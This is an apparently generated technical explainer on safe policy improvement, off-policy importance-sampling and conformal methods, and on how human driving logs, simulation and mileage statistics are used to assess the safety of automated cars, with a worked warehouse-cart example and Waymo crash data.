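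The method worked much better in practice than the formula suggests. Simão and colleagues trained policies for a simulated helicopter on 1,000 datasets of each size, using neural networks and approximate counts of similar states. The old policy scored 2.27 on average. In the table, "better" is the share of new policies that beat this average, and "low score" is the score that 99% of them exceeded. The estimated policies come from a neural network trained to predict the logged actions.

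| Method | Better, 3,000 transitions | Low score | Better, 10,000 transitions | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, old policy known | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, old policy estimated | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft method, old policy known | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft method, old policy estimated | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Standard deep Q-learning | 0.1% | −1.00 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

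With 3,000 transitions and an estimated old policy, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the new policies did no better than the old one. An engineer with a single log can't tell whether their new policy is among them.

### Reducing the number of samples

Most of the logarithm in the threshold comes from the term 2^|X|, which allows for a row that can lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by splitting each transition into a series of yes-or-no steps. For a row with three next states, the first step decides whether the run moves to state 1, and if not, the second decides between states 2 and 3. Only the proof uses this model, so the algorithm stays the same. The term inside the logarithm becomes 8|X|²|A|²/δ, so the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of linearly. A second version replaces the general L1 bound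 with an interval from the beta distribution, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better.

The table gives the samples needed per pair for the settings above, without credit for any estimated gain.

| Bound | 25 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB with copying | 32.8 million | 101 million |
| Yes-or-no steps | 18.3 million | 21.8 million |
| Yes-or-no steps with beta intervals | 13.3 million | 16.8 million |

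Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers are still infeasible. In their experiments, they started from a low SPIBB threshold, calculated the loss it permits, and used the new bounds to find lower thresholds that permit the same loss. Over 1,000 repetitions on the 25-state grid, the beta version began to improve on the old policy with about half as much data as SPIBB needed.

Knowing which rows share the same probabilities can save far more data. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the counts of all such rows before applying the threshold. They also remove an action before looking at any data if its best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. They tested both ideas on five benchmarks with 1,024 random seeds and, in most cases, a threshold of 200. Pooling made SPIBB more than 100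 times as data-efficient on a grid and in a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Removing actions gave gains of up to about 100 times on two other benchmarks. A more exact test for useless actions was impractical because the faster of two solvers needed six hours to check a single state-action pair.

Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate affects every row in the group. On three benchmarks, the worst results fell further below the old policy's level than with standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that these losses were within the permitted margin, but the margin was about 2,895 on the Taxi benchmark. At a threshold of 200 and a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives a margin of more than 20 times Vmax, and since two policies can never differ by more than twice Vmax, no possible result could have fallen outside it.

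The cart example shows the same danger. If its 20 crossings count as separate places with ten goes each, a threshold of 100 makes SPIBB copy the old policy. Pooling them gives 200 goes, which is enough for SPIBB to switch to "always go".

### What a relative promise leaves out

**The old policy may be unsafe.** Galesloot and colleagues point out in their work on shielding that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline and does not limit the actual risk of the new policy. If the warehouse permits a 1% risk per route, the old cart exceeds this limit at 2.3%, and a successor that copies it will too. Losses can also accumulate. If engineers replace the policy ten times, comparing each new policy only with the previous one and allowing a loss of 0.01 each time, the last policy may be 0.1 worse than the first. The permitted error probabilities also add up.

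**A policy can raise the average score while causing more rare disasters.** Suppose a shift under the old policy earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 100. With a 2% collision risk per shift, the old policy averages 98 points. A faster policy that earns 110 points per shift, with a 10% risk, averages 100, so it counts as an improvement by this measure even though it causes five times as many collisions.

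*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by keeping separate scores, for example for speed and collisions, and requiring the new policy to be no worse than the old one on each, up to the margin. Adding scores requires little extra data, because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of scores. Discounting can still distort the collision score. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision at the twentieth crossing counts only 38% as much as one at the first.

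**The system may change.** Both values in the promise refer to the system that produced the log. If pedestrians behave differently around the new controller, the log doesn't show how either policy performs under that changed behavior. A comparison that holds for every model in Ξ still holds if the changed system is in Ξ, but the log gives no reason to expect that it will be.

### Adding a limit on the risk

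Satija and colleagues also describe how to turn the relative promise into an absolute one. The log shows how often the old policy's runs ended in a collision. Engineers add together an upper limit on that risk, the estimated change under the new policy, and an allowance for estimation error. If the total exceeds the permitted risk, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. This method needs good coverage only where the new policy departs from the old one, because the logged runs already include the consequences of everything the new policy copies.

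The cart's log amounts to about 500 routes with ten collisions, so the old policy's risk is at most 3.4% per route with 95% confidence. A permitted risk of 5% leaves 1.6 percentage points for the change and its estimation error. If the estimated change is zero, the SPIBB formula requires about 380 million samples of each free action to reduce the error to 1.6 points. Bounding the new policy's risk directly is much easier for this cart. The 9,800 logged waits already limit the risk of "always wait" to 3.7%, because that calculation accounts for how rare collisions are.

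Galesloot and colleagues apply their shield before the improvement step. The shield sets a minimum for the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, so engineers have to list the target states, the unsafe states and the possible transitions. SPIBB then chooses only among the actions that the shield permits. This improved both the average and the worst results on most of the four benchmarks, especially with little data. However, improvement is guaranteed only within the restricted MDP, and the old policy may fall outside that MDP if it sometimes took a forbidden action.

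The shield needs enough data to bound the risk of each action it permits and of at least one safe way to continue. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity, but it requires a lot of data. For the cart, it gives an upper bound on risk of 1.7% for one wait and 29% for 20 waits, so a shield with a 10% limit would forbid even waiting at the start of the route. Lowering the bound for the route below 10% would take about 140,000 logged waits.

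SPIBB needs no data on an action it copies, but the action still has to pass this test. With only 200 logged go actions, the Hoeffding limit for a single go is 11.3%, so the shield would forbid going at every crossing.

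## Can logged runs be reweighted to test a new controller?

Most of the bounds so far depend on estimated transition probabilities. Engineers can also test a new controller without a model by reusing whole logged runs. They give more weight to runs that the new controller would produce more often than the old one did, and less to the others. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

### Weighting whole runs

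The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. If we divide a run's probability under the new controller π by its probability under the logging policy π_b, everything except the action probabilities cancels. The result is the run's weight:

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t), with t running over the steps of the run.

Let F be 1 if the run enters an unsafe state within the horizon and 0 otherwise. The estimated reachability probability from n logged runs is then

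(1/n) Σ_i w_i · F_i.

This estimate is correct on average if the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the new controller may take.

Reweighting requires the probability with which the logging policy chose each recorded action, but not the transition probabilities. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) points out that the recorded states don't have to include everything that affects the next state.

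Engineers who know these probabilities can correct even the log of the operator who looked for pedestrians before going. All ten collisions in that log happened when a person was present, and in those cases the operator went 10% of the time. Each collision therefore has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, for a controller that always goes. The estimated risk is 100/10,000, or 1%, which is correct even though the log doesn't record whether a person was present. If the engineers instead use the operator's overall frequency of going, 50%, each weight is only 2 and the estimate is 0.2%. Software can store the probability of each choice it makes, but a human operator can't report the probabilities of their own choices.

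### Weights that multiply

The old cart went at 2% of crossings, so for "always go" each logged go has a weight of 50 and each logged wait has a weight of zero. If the true risk is 1% per go, the estimated collision risk per crossing from 10,000 logged crossings has a standard error of 0.71 percentage points. Counting collisions directly in 200 goes is about as precise.

Over a whole route, the weights multiply. A run of 20 goes has a weight of 50^20, or about 10^34, and the old cart would produce such a run about once in 10^34 routes. Of the roughly 500 routes in the log, about ten begin with a go, and the chance that none begins with two in a row is 82%. A log of this size gives an estimated risk of exactly zero about 90% of the time. The estimate is still correct on average, at 18.2%, because extremely rare logs give enormous estimates. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point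 would take about 8 × 10^35 routes.

Guo and colleagues prove that the mean squared error can grow at least in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of decisions. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which lowers the variance but introduces some bias, and it can still need on the order of 2^H runs. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that exponential growth is typical of long runs when the two policies differ. As the runs get longer, the weight of a typical run approaches zero.

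Only decisions on which the two controllers differ contribute to this growth. If the new cart always goes at one crossing and otherwise copies the old one, no run has a weight above 50, however long the route.

Engineers can also weight each step by its occupancy ratio, which is at most 50 for this cart. Liu and colleagues prove that this ratio equals the average weight of the logged runs that reach the same state-action pair at the same step. For example, among the runs that go at the third crossing, about one in 2,500 also went at the first two. Those runs each have a weight of 50^3, or 125,000, and the rest have a weight of zero, so the average is 50. With exact occupancy ratios, a little over 80,000 routes would reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

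Under suitable conditions, the variance with exact ratios grows no faster than the square of the horizon, though in short problems it can be higher than with whole-run weights. In practice, engineers have to estimate the ratios, which requires a state that contains all relevant information and usually also requires a model. They then lose the main advantages of weighting whole runs.

### How many logged runs count

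The effective sample size shows how unevenly the weights are distributed. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* gives the formula

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

If k runs have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the effective sample size is k. For "always wait", it is about 334 of the cart's 500 routes, because the old cart waited every time on about two thirds of them. For "always go", the log probably has no complete route with a non-zero weight.

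The effective sample size can be very small in medical logs. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluates treatment policies for stroke patients with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the 44,894 patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for a learned policy on a test set of 500 patients. One patient had almost all the weight, so the estimate depended almost entirely on that patient's outcome.

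A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example in which half of the new distribution's probability falls on one outcome that is very rare in the old one. Until that outcome appears in the sample, every observation has a weight of 1/2. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is as large as possible, even though the sample misses half of the new distribution's probability. Engineers can detect this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 1/2 here.

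### When the log contains no failures

In the log, the cart goes 200 times without a collision. Every term in the estimate for "always go" is therefore zero, which makes the estimated risk and its sample variance zero too. A normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to zero, and so does resampling the log. The engineers would certify zero risk for the more dangerous controller, as they did with the plug-in model.

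*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that practitioners commonly use such normal approximations because strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic. The paper's estimator combines a model's predictions with weighted corrections from the log. It would not help here, because the plug-in model predicts no collisions after going and the log contains none to correct that prediction.

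Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small sample variance does not reliably indicate accuracy in general. The sample variance is likely to fall below any given tolerance by a sample size that doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are, but the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large.

The engineers can detect the problem by also estimating the probability of a safe route. No logged route consists of 20 goes, so this estimate is zero as well. The two estimates should add up to about 1, but they add up to zero.

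Missing failures can also make a harmful medical policy look good. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so most recorded deaths followed treatment. These deaths get a weight near zero, so the policy gets a misleadingly high score.

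### Bounds with a stated confidence

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a lower bound on a policy's expected score, where each run scores between 0 and 1. For safety, a run can score 1 if it stays safe and 0 otherwise.

The main difficulty is that a few weighted scores can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap every weighted score at a limit c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. If Y is the average capped score and V the sample variance of the capped scores, the bound is

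Y − √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The engineers must choose c without using the runs from which they compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c.

One test of the bound used a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. A weighted score could be as high as 10^9.4, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. The average was 0.191. The new lower bound was 0.154, while Hoeffding's inequality gave about −5.8 million.

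For one crossing under "always go", c is 50, Y is 1 and V is 49. With 10,000 crossings and 95% confidence, the cart passes safely at least 76.7% of the time, so the risk is at most 23.3%. Carter and Woolson's formula gave an upper bound of 1.49% on the risk for the same 200 goes. The weighted bound is much looser partly because it also allows for chance variation in how often the old cart went. For a route of 20 crossings, the lower bound on safety is zero, so the engineers get no certificate.

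Capping weighted failures would lower the estimated risk, so the cap has to apply to safe runs instead. Actions that the logging policy never takes raise a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues show that leaving these actions out lowers the average score, which keeps a lower bound on safety valid but would make an upper bound on risk invalid.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use the bound to test a policy before deployment. They choose one candidate policy using a fifth of the logged runs and test it on the rest. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound reaches a threshold the user sets. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

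The test can require a lot of data. In a simulation of online advertising with 20 decisions per user, the old policy got 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. It took two million logged runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A t-test or bootstrap needs less data, but its confidence level is only approximate.

### Predicting the outcome of a single run

An average can hide large differences between runs. Conformal prediction instead gives a set that contains the outcome of a new run with a chosen probability. Engineers train a predictor and measure its errors on separate calibration runs. For 95% coverage, they choose a threshold that about 95% of these errors fall below. The set for a new run contains every outcome within that threshold of the prediction. This works for any predictor if the calibration runs and the new run come from the same distribution.

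For the cart, the outcome could be its smallest distance from a pedestrian. If the 95% set always excludes a distance of zero, the collision risk is at most 5%. Showing that the risk is at most 0.1% this way takes at least 999 calibration runs, even if the new controller is the same as the old one.

When the controller changes, the logged runs no longer have the distribution that the new controller would produce. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, correct this by randomly selecting logged runs so that each action appears about as often as it would under the new controller. If the new controller makes the cart go half the time, their method would keep 98% of the logged goes and 2% of the logged waits, or 196 of each. The method then adjusts for any difference in starting conditions that the selection introduces.

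The coverage guarantee holds for any sample size if the logging probabilities are known. If engineers have to estimate them, it holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. In a test with data from a video platform that showed users pop-ups at random, sets with a 90% target had 89.6% to 91.0% coverage. But the number of usable runs shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions. For the cart that goes half the time, only about 0.15% of logged runs would remain after two crossings.

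### Predicting how several agents move

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) presents MA-COPP, which predicts the joint paths of several agents after one or more of them, called ego agents, change policy. The other agents keep their policies, so their action probabilities cancel out of a path's weight, which depends only on the ego agents' actions.

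The error threshold depends on the weight of the future path, which is not yet known. MA-COPP simulates possible futures with a learned model and uses the largest weight it finds among plausible paths. If it misses a larger weight, the predicted region may be too small. If one path would have more than 5% of the total weight (its own included), the 95% region becomes unbounded.

In the first test environment, three simulated particles had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The researchers changed one particle's policy by making it choose "down" with an extra probability of 10% to 30%, and predicted 8 or 12 steps ahead. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its 95% coverage target even at the smallest change. MA-COPP kept 95% coverage up to an extra probability of 20% and fell somewhat below that at higher values. Up to 6.6% of test cases had unbounded prediction regions.

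The second environment was a simulated race between three cars. The ego car's logged policy took random actions 20% of the time, and its new policies did so 30% to 70% of the time. The table shows the coverage of predictions four steps ahead.

| Random actions under the new policy | Ordinary method, old runs | MA-COPP, old runs | Ordinary method, new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% |
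| 50% | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 94.2% |

This was a mild test because, even under the largest change, the ordinary method did only about one percentage point worse than calibration on runs of the new policy. Kuipers and colleagues note that larger changes can make the guarantee trivial because the weights grow quickly.

### The same reactions under a new controller

Importance sampling and these conformal methods both assume that other agents respond by the same rule as before, but the agents' behavior can still change under that rule. If pedestrians step back whenever the cart starts moving, they will step back more often for a cart that always goes, and the weights account for this. The weights can also account for a pedestrian who becomes more careful after seeing the cart go twice on the same route, provided that pedestrians in the logged runs reacted to the same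 history in the same way.

The weights are wrong if the rule itself changes, for example because pedestrians learn over several weeks that carts no longer wait. The transition probabilities before and after deployment then don't cancel. A correct weight would also need the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones, but the log contains no information about the new ones. Kuipers and colleagues kept the other agents' policies fixed in both environments, so their results don't cover this case.

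## What do human driving logs show about an automated driver's safety?

Developers of automated cars have thousands of hours of recorded human driving, and they want to know how safely an automated driver would handle the same roads. A naturalistic driving log records everyday traffic rather than a staged test. Some logs come from volunteers who let researchers fit cameras and sensors to their cars, as more than 3,000 US drivers did for the SHRP 2 study in the early 2010s. Others come from test vehicles driven by humans. The public dataset nuPlan holds more than 1,000 hours of driving. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cuts it into nine-second scenes at ten frames per second. Each frame gives the positions and movements of nearby road users, and each scene includes a detailed map.

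Engineers use human driving records in four main ways.

| Use | What carries over to a new driver | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting models of other road users | Their reactions to driving that resembles the recorded driving | Their reactions to moves that human drivers rarely make |
| Replaying recorded scenes | The road layout and the starting positions | What others do once the new driver leaves the recorded path |
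| Estimating how often hazards arise | Hazards that arise whoever is driving | Hazards that depend on the driver's own speed and distance |
| Setting a human crash benchmark | The rate to beat on the same roads | The new driver's own crash rate |

Sensor logs are too short to measure the human crash rate used as a benchmark. If nuPlan's cars averaged 25 miles per hour, 1,000 hours of driving covered 25,000 miles. The human crash rate in *TeraSim* (2025) is 1.86 per million miles, so a log that long would contain about 0.05 crashes on average. Researchers therefore take human crash rates from police reports, insurance claims and mileage statistics. Human drivers also react to things that sensors don't record, such as a pedestrian's glance, so their logs can be confounded in the same way as the walkway operator's.

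### Small errors lead away from the recorded states

Human drivers rarely let a car drift half out of its lane, so logs contain few examples of how to recover. This is a problem for imitation learning, which trains a controller to predict what the human did in each recorded situation.

Suppose a controller trained to imitate human drivers makes one wrong decision in every 1,000 on recorded situations. At ten decisions per second, it makes at least one error in 7.7% of eight-second runs. If it recovered immediately each time, it would average 0.08 wrong decisions per run. But an error can take the car into a situation that the log doesn't contain. In the worst case, every later decision is then wrong too, and the average rises to about 3.2 per run, 40 times as many. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the difference between the imitator's total loss and the expert's can grow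 with εT², where ε is the imitator's error rate on the expert's states and T is the number of decisions.

As with model errors, this square doesn't apply to the probability of a crash. Until its first error, the imitator visits the same states as the expert, so its errors raise the crash probability by at most εT, or 8 percentage points here. This bound assumes that every error ends in a crash. The share of errors that do may be far smaller, but we can't tell from the log how small.

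Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator drives, an expert gives the right action for each state the imitator reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. If the imitator learns to recover from its errors, the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. DAgger requires a safety driver on a real road, or a simulator whose scenes stay realistic away from the recorded path.

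In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of this kind. It turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene and renders what the car's cameras would see from other positions. They tested planners, the software that chooses a car's path. One planner, UniAD, scored 0.52 out of 1 when it started on the recorded path and 0.25 when it started three metres to the side. Over this range, it kept at least 94% of its accuracy in detecting other road users, so missed detections don't explain the drop, although other parts of its perception may have got worse.

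### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded situation and scores the path it proposes. The car never follows that path, so the next situation is also one the human driver reached. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car carries out each plan, and the planner must plan next from wherever the car ends up. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the open-loop test scores a policy on the expert's distribution of states, while the closed-loop test scores it on the policy's own. The open-loop test therefore averages the error over the log instead of over the new controller's occupancy.

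Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* For seven planners, they found no significant correlation between the closed-loop score and the distance between the planned and recorded paths. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest closed-loop score. They also cite an earlier result in which a small network matched the best open-loop scores of its time using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about its surroundings.

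A more elaborate open-loop test, NAVSIM, checks four seconds of the planned path for collisions, departures from the road, progress and comfort. Across eight planners, its total score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. This correlation is much better, but it provides little evidence about safety. Progress along the route was the best single predictor, at 0.83, while the collision score reached only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so the collision score barely distinguished them. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so the planner with the best collision score ranked only fifth on the closed-loop score.

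*iPad* (2025) reports that, among versions of a single planner saved at different stages of training, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. A likely reason is that recorded cars in the open-loop test don't react, so the score penalises plans that would be safe if other drivers gave way.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a planner for four seconds from the recorded situation and for another four from nearby artificial situations, which cover some of the states the planner's own errors could lead to. The results correlated strongly with closed-loop scores, particularly for learned planners.

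### Replayed and reactive traffic

In the simplest closed-loop simulation, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. This is accurate as long as the new driver does what the human did. If the new driver brakes earlier, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and drives into the back of the test car.

Li and colleagues ran four planners in recorded scenes, first with replayed traffic and then with cars that brake when something blocks their path. They counted a collision as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster car hit it from behind. With replayed traffic, 195 of 656 runs had a collision that wasn't the planner's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. Only 6% followed hard braking by the planner's car. With reactive traffic, the number of such runs fell to 9. The number of runs with a collision that was the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, but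 this change could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10).

Zhang and colleagues chose 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which a changed path for the test car would create a conflict that other drivers could reasonably avoid. With replayed traffic, the test car collided in 83% of them. This figure doesn't apply to ordinary scenes. *Apollo World* (2026) reports that on its ordinary test set, 92.3% of runs passed the collision check with replayed traffic and 98.9% passed with reactive traffic.

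Reactive simulation avoids these artificial crashes, but its results depend on the model of the other drivers. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that sets a car's speed from the distance and speed of the car ahead. *CaRL* (2025) gives nuPlan scores out of 100 for replayed traffic and for traffic that follows this rule. Between the first and the second, the score of a planner trained to imitate human driving fell from 90 to 83, while the score of one trained by trial and error in simulation fell from 91.3 to 90.6. The recorded human drive's score fell from 93.5 to 80.3. That drive took place in real traffic, so at least part of the drop must come from the simulated traffic.

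*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a model learned from recorded traffic. The model controls the cars most likely to interact with the test car, while the others replay their recorded movements. The table shows scores on a set of difficult scenes.

| Driver | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
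| Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |

PDM-Closed ranks first of the three planners with rule-based simulated traffic and last with learned traffic. Peng and colleagues consider the learned traffic more realistic, and by their measures it is closer to recorded behaviour. But the learned planners also imitate recorded driving, so they may score better in the new test because they resemble the simulated traffic.

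### How traffic models behave away from the log

A learned traffic model has the same coverage problem as the controller it is used to test, because it was trained on how people respond to human drivers and is then used to simulate how they respond to an automated one.

Zhang and colleagues tested six learned models in two settings. In the first, each model controlled every car, including the test car, to reproduce realistic traffic. In the second, the test car followed a changed path that the model couldn't control. For the three models that matched the log most closely, an average of about 0.01 cars per scene hit the test car through their own fault in the first setting, and 0.14 in the second. Unfamiliar situations don't explain the whole increase, because in the first setting the model could also coordinate the test car with the others. A closer match to the log didn't guarantee better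 reactions. One model reproduced recorded paths less accurately than another, yet its cars hit the test car about a quarter as often. Models that updated their plans more than once a second generally reacted better.

The pedestrian model in the AETHER simulator uses an assumption to fill a gap in the logged data. Near the kerb, a pedestrian steps onto the road within a short time Δt with probability 1 − exp(−λΔt). The rate λ depends on the gap in traffic, the time spent waiting, the distance to the kerb, the walking speed, whether there is a marked crossing and whether the approaching car is yielding. Li and colleagues fitted most of these effects to recorded road entries, but they set the effect of yielding by assumption because the recordings contained few cases of it. This effect may be the most important one for an automated car that yields much more often than human drivers do.

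### Hazards depend on the driver

Logs also show how often drivers encounter hazards, such as another car cutting in. The frequency of some hazards depends on how the recorded person drove, but others, such as a fallen branch, occur regardless of the driver.

Suppose human drivers leave a long gap to the car ahead on 10% of their motorway miles. Other cars cut in once every 10 miles when the gap is long and once every 50 miles when it is short. The log then averages 0.028 cut-ins per mile. An automated car that always leaves a long gap would experience 0.1 per mile, about 3.6 times as many. Each cut-in might be less dangerous because there is more room, but a test of this car based on the human average would include too few of them.

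Engineers can correct the frequency of cut-ins by estimating it separately for each gap length and weighting the estimates by how often the new car leaves each gap. They need enough recorded miles with long gaps, and they have to assume that the gap itself caused the difference in frequency. If people mostly leave long gaps in light traffic, where few cars can cut in, the log would understate how often cars cut into long gaps in heavy traffic.

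### How many miles does a proof of safety take?

A developer can avoid traffic models by driving the new car on real roads and counting crashes. Under Carter and Woolson's formula for a record without failures, the car has to drive about 3/r miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below r crashes per mile.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this calculation to fatal accidents. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The rate has changed little, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

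A car that is safer than a human driver can easily fail this test. If its true fatality rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, fatal events, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

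The zero-crash test takes far fewer miles for more frequent events. At a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles, it takes about 1.6 million miles. But a lower overall crash rate doesn't prove a lower death rate, because a new driver can have a different mix of minor and severe crashes.

### Testing dangerous scenes more often

Most miles are uneventful, so developers can save time by simulating mainly dangerous situations. They then have to correct for having made these situations more common, using importance weights that apply to the traffic instead of the controller. If a scene has probability p in the traffic model and probability q in the test, its weight is p/q. They know both numbers because they built the model and the test.

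Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of every 100,000 scenes, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those. Its crash rate is one in 10 million scenes, and seeing 100 crashes in ordinary simulation takes about a billion scenes. An accelerated test, in which half of the scenes contain the cut-in, produces the same number of crashes in 20,000 scenes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/20,000, which is again one in 10 million. The standard error is about 10% with either method, but the accelerated test needs 1/50,000 as many scenes.

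Shuo Feng and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated cars to choose when to make a dangerous move and which one. To make learning feasible, they kept only the moments that mattered for safety in the training data. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. They also used it on test tracks, where a real automated car drove among simulated ones.

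**Failures in ordinary scenes.** The test has to include the scenes that are dangerous for this car. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in one of every 10 million ordinary scenes, perhaps because low sun blinds a camera. These crashes double its true crash rate. The accelerated test includes only 10,000 ordinary scenes, so it has about a 0.1% chance of containing such a crash, and its estimate will almost always be half the true rate. Human logs can't rule out this problem, because they show what was dangerous for people.

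If the traffic model is wrong and cut-ins occur in three of every 100,000 scenes, the true crash rate from cut-ins is three in 10 million. The test still gives an estimate of one in 10 million, with a standard error of about 10%.

Experiments show how large such errors could be. In a set of scenes with dense interactions, *Apollo World* reports collisions in 2.1% of runs with the most cautious simulated drivers, 3.8% with the default ones and 15.6% with the most aggressive. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, about half of the runs switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated runs with the original traffic. The replacement changed both the number of cars and their behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

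*TeraSim* estimates that Autoware Universe, an open-source planner, crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles when given perfect information about its surroundings, about 2,000 times the human rate. If the simulated drivers behave more dangerously than real ones, the simulator causes part of this gap. One check is to run recorded human drives through the same traffic model, since a realistic model should rarely produce crashes in drives that ended safely.

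### Crash rates of driverless cars

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the largest such comparison with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The intervals are based on exact Poisson limits for Waymo's crash counts and ignore uncertainty in the human benchmark.

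| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The top row is based on about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result, although that mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation.

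The human benchmark uses police reports for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo drives, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Location matters because the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

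**Unreported crashes.** Waymo has to report every injury crash, but people don't report many of theirs. The injury benchmark therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't corrected for unreported crashes.

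*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the number of injury crashes even if the driving is no better. Waymo answers that airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injury crashes.

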